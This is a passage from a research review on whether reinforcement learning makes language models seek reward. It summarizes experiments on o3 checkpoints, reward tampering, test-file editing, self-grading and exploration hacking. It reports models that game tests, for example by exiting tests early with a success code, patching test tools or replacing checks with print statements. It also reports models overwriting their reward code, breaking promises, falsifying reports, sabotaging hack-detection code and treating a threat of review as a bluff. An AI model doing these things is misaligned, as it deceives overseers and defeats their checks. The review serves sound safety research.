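These figures exclude everyone who never tried the drug, including the people whose foresight worked best. They also depend on memory, since such studies typically ask people who have ever used a drug to look back over their lives, as *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users of Alcohol, Nicotine, Cannabis* (2016) notes. Overall, the human evidence supports the commenter's view of people who recognize a danger and stay away from it, and Gao's view of many people who have already been exposed.

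### Where people differ from trained networks

The brain has no single equivalent of the number that the coding agent's algorithm reads from a file. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine in the brain, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure. Dopamine surges from amphetamine or L-DOPA affect how much people want more of the drug, but correlate poorly with how much they like it. A person can therefore crave something without enjoying it, and it is unclear whether craving or enjoyment corresponds to the reward in training.

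Stimulation can also strengthen a desire for something else. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who received deep brain stimulation along with L-DOPA. In the first weeks she was euphoric and fell in love with two neurologists. Over time, the effect narrowed to a persistent shopping addiction. Her case is closer to Turner's view, in which reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions accompany it, than to a desire for reward itself.

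People also have more control over their exposure than a network in training does. Getting an electrode takes surgery and many deliberate steps, and a person can stop at any of them. Developers choose a network's tasks, run thousands of attempts, and sample its actions partly at random. If the algorithm can learn from another agent's records, the policy's own caution may make no difference.

An on-policy algorithm gives the policy more influence over the experiences it learns from. Suppose the coding agent opens the folder containing the score file in 1% of episodes, and overwrites its score in one of every 10,000 of those. The overall rate of overwriting is one in a million. If the agent opened the folder in only one of every 10,000 episodes, the rate would fall to one in 100 million, and the algorithm would need a hundred times as many episodes to learn overwriting. In *Exploration Hacking*,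 Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can resist reinforcement learning by limiting what they explore.

This avoidance also has to survive training. Suppose the folder also contains notes that raise the reward for honest work from 0.8 to 0.85. An agent that opens it 1% of the time averages 0.8005, so the push toward opening it is 0.01 × 0.0495, or about 0.0005. That is about 2,500 times the push toward overwriting at a rate of one in a million. Training would therefore weaken the agent's habit of avoiding the folder, even if no episode included overwriting. Once the agent opens the folder routinely, it overwrites about once in 10,000 episodes unless it has also learned to be careful inside the folder. A policy can most easily keep avoiding a danger when doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

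### Policies that are optimal given themselves

A policy can also affect its training by changing the rewards its actions receive. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study tasks in which rewards depend on the policy as well as the action. Their example is a self-driving car known to be cautious. Other drivers cut in front of it because they expect it to give way, so careful driving receives less reward than it would if the car were sometimes aggressive.

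"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that value-based learners such as Q-learning, which choose actions by their estimated values, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost always, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If some other action were better, the estimates would eventually show this and the agent would switch.

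A ratifiable policy need not be the best one. Suppose two copies of the coding agent work side by side, and tampering succeeds only if both attempt it. Using the payoffs of a coordination game from the paper, each copy earns 2 if both tamper, 1 if both work honestly, and 0 if they do different things. Both follow the same policy, which tampers with probability *p*. The average rewards are

tampering: 2*p*, and honest work: 1 − *p*.

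At *p* = 0.01, tampering earns 0.02 and honest work earns 0.99. The other copy is almost always honest, so each trial of tampering makes tampering look worse. A policy that never tampers is ratifiable and earns 1, although one that always tampers would earn 2. Tampering is the better choice only when *p* exceeds one third. The honest policy is stable here without any foresight, much as in the self-confirming traps that arise when a network has not practised the better action.

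The same theorem can also favour wireheading when honesty would earn more. Suppose developers measure the share *h* of episodes in which the agent leaves its score alone, and give it a fast computer with probability *h*. With the fast computer, honest work earns 10 and overwriting the score earns 15. Without it, honest work earns 0 and overwriting earns 5. Bell and colleagues use these payoffs for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about an agent whose choices someone else can predict.

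Whether or not the agent has the fast computer, overwriting earns 5 more. But the policy's average reward is

*J* = *h* × 10*h* + (1 − *h*)(5 + 10*h*) = 5 + 5*h*,

which is highest when the agent never overwrites. A value-based learner cannot settle there, because at *h* = 1 it would estimate honest work at 10 and overwriting at 15. The only ratifiable policy always overwrites and earns 5, half of what an honest policy would earn. An algorithm that compared the total rewards of whole policies could find the honest one.

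If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates for them may stay wrong. Bell and colleagues prove that it must then satisfy only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. In the original coding example, where honest work earns 0.8 and overwriting earns 1, the agent can therefore stay honest permanently if it stops exploring, but not if it keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate. This is a formal counterpart to the commenter's claim, though the theorem does not show that a policy can cause such an outcome.

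In a problem called Death in Damascus, some learners never converge on a policy. The agent must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where it predicts the agent will be. The best policy is to choose each city with probability one half, but a learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value can't keep to that policy.

Bell and colleagues did not study policy-gradient methods, which developers use for most language models. But the standard policy gradient has a similar limitation, because its derivation treats the reward for each episode as fixed while the weights change. In the example with the fast computer, the gradient would include the extra 5 that overwriting earns in each episode but not the effect of overwriting on how often the agent gets the computer, so it would also push the agent toward overwriting.

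## What trained language models show about reward-seeking

The positions in this dispute imply different behavior in language models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. If Gao is right, stronger training should produce more models that interfere with their graders whenever they have access and would gain from it. Christiano's argument about ordinary episodes implies a milder and more common effect, in which models increasingly base their choices on what they think the grader will reward, even where they cannot tamper with anything. On Turner's account, models will repeat shortcuts that earned reward in training but will rarely abandon a task to raise the reward signal.

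All three can accept that models cheat on tests, so a high rate of cheating does not show which is right. Good behaviour in training is even weaker evidence, because a reward-seeker and an agent that wants working programs write the same code when working programs earn the reward. As Højmark and colleagues point out, training then has nothing to penalize in the reward-seeker. More varied tasks do not help, because a reward-seeker that predicts each grader correctly does well on those too. The two agents would behave differently only if they came to believe something different about the grader.

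### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, change those beliefs by fine-tuning. They take two copies of a model. One trains on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer for-loops. The other trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then write ordinary Python programs. If *R* is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measure is

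*R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users.

Fine-tuning a model on documents that describe what each party wants makes those claims part of what the model takes to be background knowledge. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may not believe an odd claim about its grader, or may take it for a test. When GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences in its prompt, it treated it as a test and wrote code in the users' style. The documents imitate news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, with about 4,600 for each party's preference. They leave out how AI models respond, so that the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

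Giving the two parties opposite preferences also closes a loophole that the researchers found in early trials, when they taught one preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and used them. A model that serves users might similarly adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it too. It cannot reason this way if it has also learned that users want the opposite.

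### Checking the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was trained to please the grader, another to please users and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for one party in tasks where the parties wanted different things, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim, and fine-tuned it on the results.

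On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for every version. The grader-pleasing version, for example, showed a gap of 81 percentage points between the grader and users. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this is because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing habit was the weakest of the three.

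That explanation is plausible, but it makes the zero point of the scale uncertain. A small positive gap does not by itself show that a model puts its grader above its users, since one set of documents may have been more convincing. Differences between versions of one model are better evidence, because every version trains on the same documents. Chance variation seems modest. Five runs of one setting on a smaller model ended with rates from 82% to 86%, although they shared most of their documents.

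### The o3 checkpoints

The main results come from four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four come from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and none had received safety training. The results therefore show what that kind of training does on its own, not how the released o3 behaves.

For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three features of coding style, both directions of preference, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the tendency to follow the grader's preference over each other party's grew. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anything they read about authorities.

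The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on programming exercises in a realistic agentic setting and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

The promise task also tested honesty. The model must edit a file with a tool that needs administrator rights, and its supervisor grants them only if it promises never to use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each copy broke its promise. The last column, calculated from these percentages, shows how many times higher the odds of a broken promise were for the first copy than for the second.

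| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly as often as the copy that learned the grader rewards finishing, which broke it 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the starting rate, perhaps because both contain a lot about honesty. In a second task, where the model can falsify reports to a regulator, the gap between the two copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

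This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, and it fits the expectation that varied training favours a general habit of satisfying graders. It isn't evidence of wireheading, because the model completes the task by breaking its promise and doesn't tamper with the reward process.

The evidence also comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on millions of words may have changed the copies in ways that nobody measured. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero in another model might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might detect an implanted belief and hide their real preferences. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval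 for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

### What the checkpoints wrote about reward

In March 2026, OpenAI published Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya's analysis of what models wrote in their reasoning during the same stretch of o3's training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

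Metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training contained no alignment tasks. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. In at least one test, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change.

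Over the same period, the observed rate of successful reward hacking in training remained very low. This combination favours Christiano's view that thoughts about the grader can spread through ordinary episodes, without the model discovering a dramatic exploit. It doesn't prove that view, because the analysis doesn't show that attempts with such thoughts earned more reward.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Fable 5, which supply part of that link. Researchers steered the model's internal activity away from its representation of graders, which changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If representing the grader helps a model earn reward, the policy gradient will tend to strengthen that representation.

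*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a more direct conflict between reward and instructions. The o3 checkpoints received a direct instruction to output an even number and a hint that an odd one would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

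In the comments on the post, one reader argued that only a model that cares about little beyond reward in the current episode would act so openly, since a schemer would avoid giving itself away. The post's author replied that the model had not yet received any safety training, so it had never had a reason to hide such behaviour. The author added that nobody can currently distinguish between the two kinds of motive in this model.

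Safety training had uneven effects. In the test with falsified logs, OpenAI reports that metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model learns that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Where the figures fell, the model may have come to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell these explanations apart.

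### Training on tasks with editable tests

The two models that learned to edit their test files during Redwood Research's training come closer to wireheading. Such editing is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' proposed standard, so ordinary on-policy learning produced a simple form of wireheading in these models.

The training also seems to have taught the models more than a narrow habit of editing tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models shifted toward the grader's preference when it conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. On average, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points and the version that edits tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned test files, so a habit of editing them would not explain why the models' coding style followed the grader's preference. The measurements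 are consistent with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b was quicker than Kimi K2.5 to learn reward-seeking and reasoned about reward more explicitly.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a model can change the program that evaluates its code. During reinforcement learning, the model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements, so that every solution passed. The researchers gave it this access to make the behaviour easy to study, and do not claim that production systems usually allow it. They note that restricting the agent's permissions would generally be simpler than their proposed method, which intervenes in the model's internal representations.

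These results confirm what we would expect from the policy gradient when an exploit is easy to reach and earns high reward. They provide little evidence about wireheading that takes several unusual steps.

### Tampering in a curriculum

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether language models that learned milder forms of gaming would go on to tamper with their own reward. The team trained models on a series of environments that invited increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that an unfinished job looked complete. They then placed the models in an environment they had not trained on, where they could edit the code that computed their reward.

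Models trained on a curriculum of milder gaming did go on to tamper with their reward, but rarely. Denison and colleagues counted 45 cases in 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) in which a model overwrote its reward, and in 7 of them it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. Turner gives the count as 8 in 33,000. Either way, the rate is far below 1%, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also notes. That review calls the generalization striking but cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally. It adds that neither retraining the models to stop the milder gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

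A rate this low shows that the models had very little inclination to tamper, but it is high enough that further training could reinforce tampering. If an algorithm needs about 35 successes to learn an action, as in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model that tampers in 0.14% of attempts would reach that number in about 25,000 attempts. At the rate Turner gives, it would take about 144,000. The number of successes actually needed could be quite different, but milder gaming had clearly made tampering common enough for an on-policy algorithm to find.

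### Telling models about the hacks first

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. Before reinforcement learning began, they taught the model about several hacks, either by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents or by describing the hacks in the prompt. One hack interferes with how the grader arrives at its score by ending the test program early with the exit code that signals success, and another does so by patching the testing tool to report every test as passed.

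The model learned to use the hacks, and it also behaved worse in settings unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked, but much of this wider misconduct disappeared.

The documents and prompts raised *p*₀, the probability that the starting model succeeds at the hack. The experiment therefore shows what reinforcement learning does with a hack the model already knows, but not how long the model would have taken to find it on its own. The experiment is closer to ordinary training than it seems, though, because new models learn from a growing body of public text about exactly these hacks.

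Models that think about reward don't always show the wider misconduct. OpenAI ran some of the same evaluations on the o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour. This may be because successful hacking was rare in o3's training.

### Letting a model grade itself

In the most controlled of these experiments, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B while letting the models set their own reward. The three tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news stories in one sentence.

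The experiment compared self-grading with two other conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. The honest and self-grading conditions used identical prompts, so any extra grade inflation under self-grading comes from the link between grade and reward, not from self-assessment itself.

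The gap between grade and accuracy was largest for summaries, where Llama-3.1-8B nearly always gave itself high grades for poor work. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that the guaranteed reward from a high grade influences a model more when good work is hard to recognize. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic but still answered 75% of the problems correctly, so a model can learn to manipulate its reward without abandoning the task.

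The experiment does not show a model breaking into a reward channel, because the designers had handed the reward over.

### A model with a rule against gaming tests

A policy that already has suitable values might refuse to exploit its grader and so never be reinforced for exploiting it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried something close to this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. The training combined synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked compliance. They then trained the model on coding environments that rewarded hacking.

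They measured the result with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the hacking rate of the original gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to hack. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training did not reduce their hacking, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks than of the original model's.

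Some of the earlier training's effect survived. On short writing tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, the models with the constitution still hacked less than the original model. The constitution's effect persisted more in situations unlike those where hacking had earned reward.

A related experiment hints at how models stop following a rule. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end of training, the models with the constitution gave such answers about as often as the original model did. In 92% of these cases, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

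These results are evidence against the hope that a policy with good values will reliably avoid experiences that would change it, but they are only a partial test. On another set of impossible coding tasks, the models with the constitution hacked about as often as the original model even before the training that rewarded hacking, so they had never fully followed the rule on those tasks. They also weren't told that a hack would alter their later conduct, which a policy needs to know to protect itself deliberately. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language-model agents in small grid worlds designed for safety research and likewise found that further reinforcement learning did not correct their reward hacking.

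Outside such experiments, an inquiry by Redwood Research and the evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's agents had spent days on coordinated attempts to trick an evaluation's automated scorer (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Turner's later reply

As reports of reward hacking multiplied, readers asked Turner whether these reports refuted his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He replied that the essay was about a different phenomenon, systems that try to increase the reward signal for its own sake. A model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests is instead gaming the specification, and he thinks nearly everything people have observed in deployed models is specification gaming. He considers *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* evidence for his view because the models almost never altered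 a plainly broken reward function.

Turner gives little weight to models that mention reward in their reasoning. A model that writes about doing something "to get higher reward" might mean only that it wants to do well, or it might be imitating how AIs talk in its training text. It might also want reward for some further purpose, or value reward in itself. Only the last reading contradicts his essay. He adds that nobody yet knows how to test reliably why a model acted as it did.

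The contrastive experiments partly answer this objection. The late o3 checkpoint keeps its promises when it learns that the grader rewards honesty, which loose wording or imitation of how AIs talk would not explain. Its beliefs about the grader therefore affect what it does. But the checkpoint may have picked up that disposition from stories about AI, and the experiments cannot show which of the two remaining readings is right, reward as a means or reward as an end.

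Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* interprets the same everyday cheating differently. It describes current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system that wants to do well in training and evaluation. This is compatible with Turner's distinction, because reward-seeking can be the motive for specification gaming, as when a model hard-codes test answers to win the grader's approval.

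Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models have already learned the concept of reward, and the stereotype of the clever AI that pursues it, when reinforcement learning begins. Giving a language model a chosen goal has also proved easier than he expected, so developers could probably instruct or train one to prioritize reward.

He still expects that reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. He says that proving him wrong would take a credible published result showing a trained system that meets three conditions. First, when given a clear choice between getting more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without the reward, it chooses the reward in more than 70% of cases across varied situations. Second, it learned this behaviour through standard training, without instructions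 to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. Third, it tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

### Measuring the results against Turner's conditions

| Result | Prefers reward to the task in over 70% of choices | Standard training | Interferes with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
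| Late o3 checkpoint (Højmark and colleagues) | Not tested, since breaking the promise also finished the task | Yes, apart from the documents used to measure it | No |
| Redwood's test-editing models | Not tested | Largely, on tasks with editable tests | Yes |
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No, since it tampered in under 1% of trials | No, since the curriculum rewarded gaming | Yes |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Not tested as a direct choice | Partly, since the model learned about the hacks first | Yes |
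| Self-grading models (Africa and Ting) | Not tested as a direct choice | Partly, since the model's own grade was its reward | Arguably, through inflated grades |

None of these results meets all three conditions. Redwood's models come closest, but they were not tested on a choice between reward and the task. The toy environment with odd and even numbers offers roughly that choice, but only in one artificial situation, and the model has no way to interfere with the reward signal.

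The condition about choice is also stricter than Gao's argument requires. Suppose the coding agent works honestly and overwrites its score only when it finds that its program is broken. If it completes the task in 80% of episodes and tampers in the other 20%, its average reward is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. This is the maximum any policy can earn, and the same as an agent that always overwrites would get. But the agent never gives up a task it could have finished, so it would fail Turner's condition even though it tampers. Evidence that a model edits its tests when it is stuck can therefore support Gao's conclusion about behaviour without counting against Turner's claim about motive.

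A fair test of the reward-seeking motive would use tasks the model can reliably complete, and would make it choose between finishing the work for no reward and raising the reward without doing the work. It would also have to keep the model from treating the choice as a test. Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs through documents because of this difficulty.

Turner also predicted where such behaviour would come from. To disprove this prediction, a result would have to meet the three conditions and at least one further requirement: researchers reproduce the behaviour in a model never trained on text about AI, they show that it persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs, or a credible analysis establishes that it arose from reinforcement learning alone. The models in these experiments all learned from ordinary text, which includes many stories of machines that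 pursue reward, and none of the experiments separates the influence of that text from the influence of later training.
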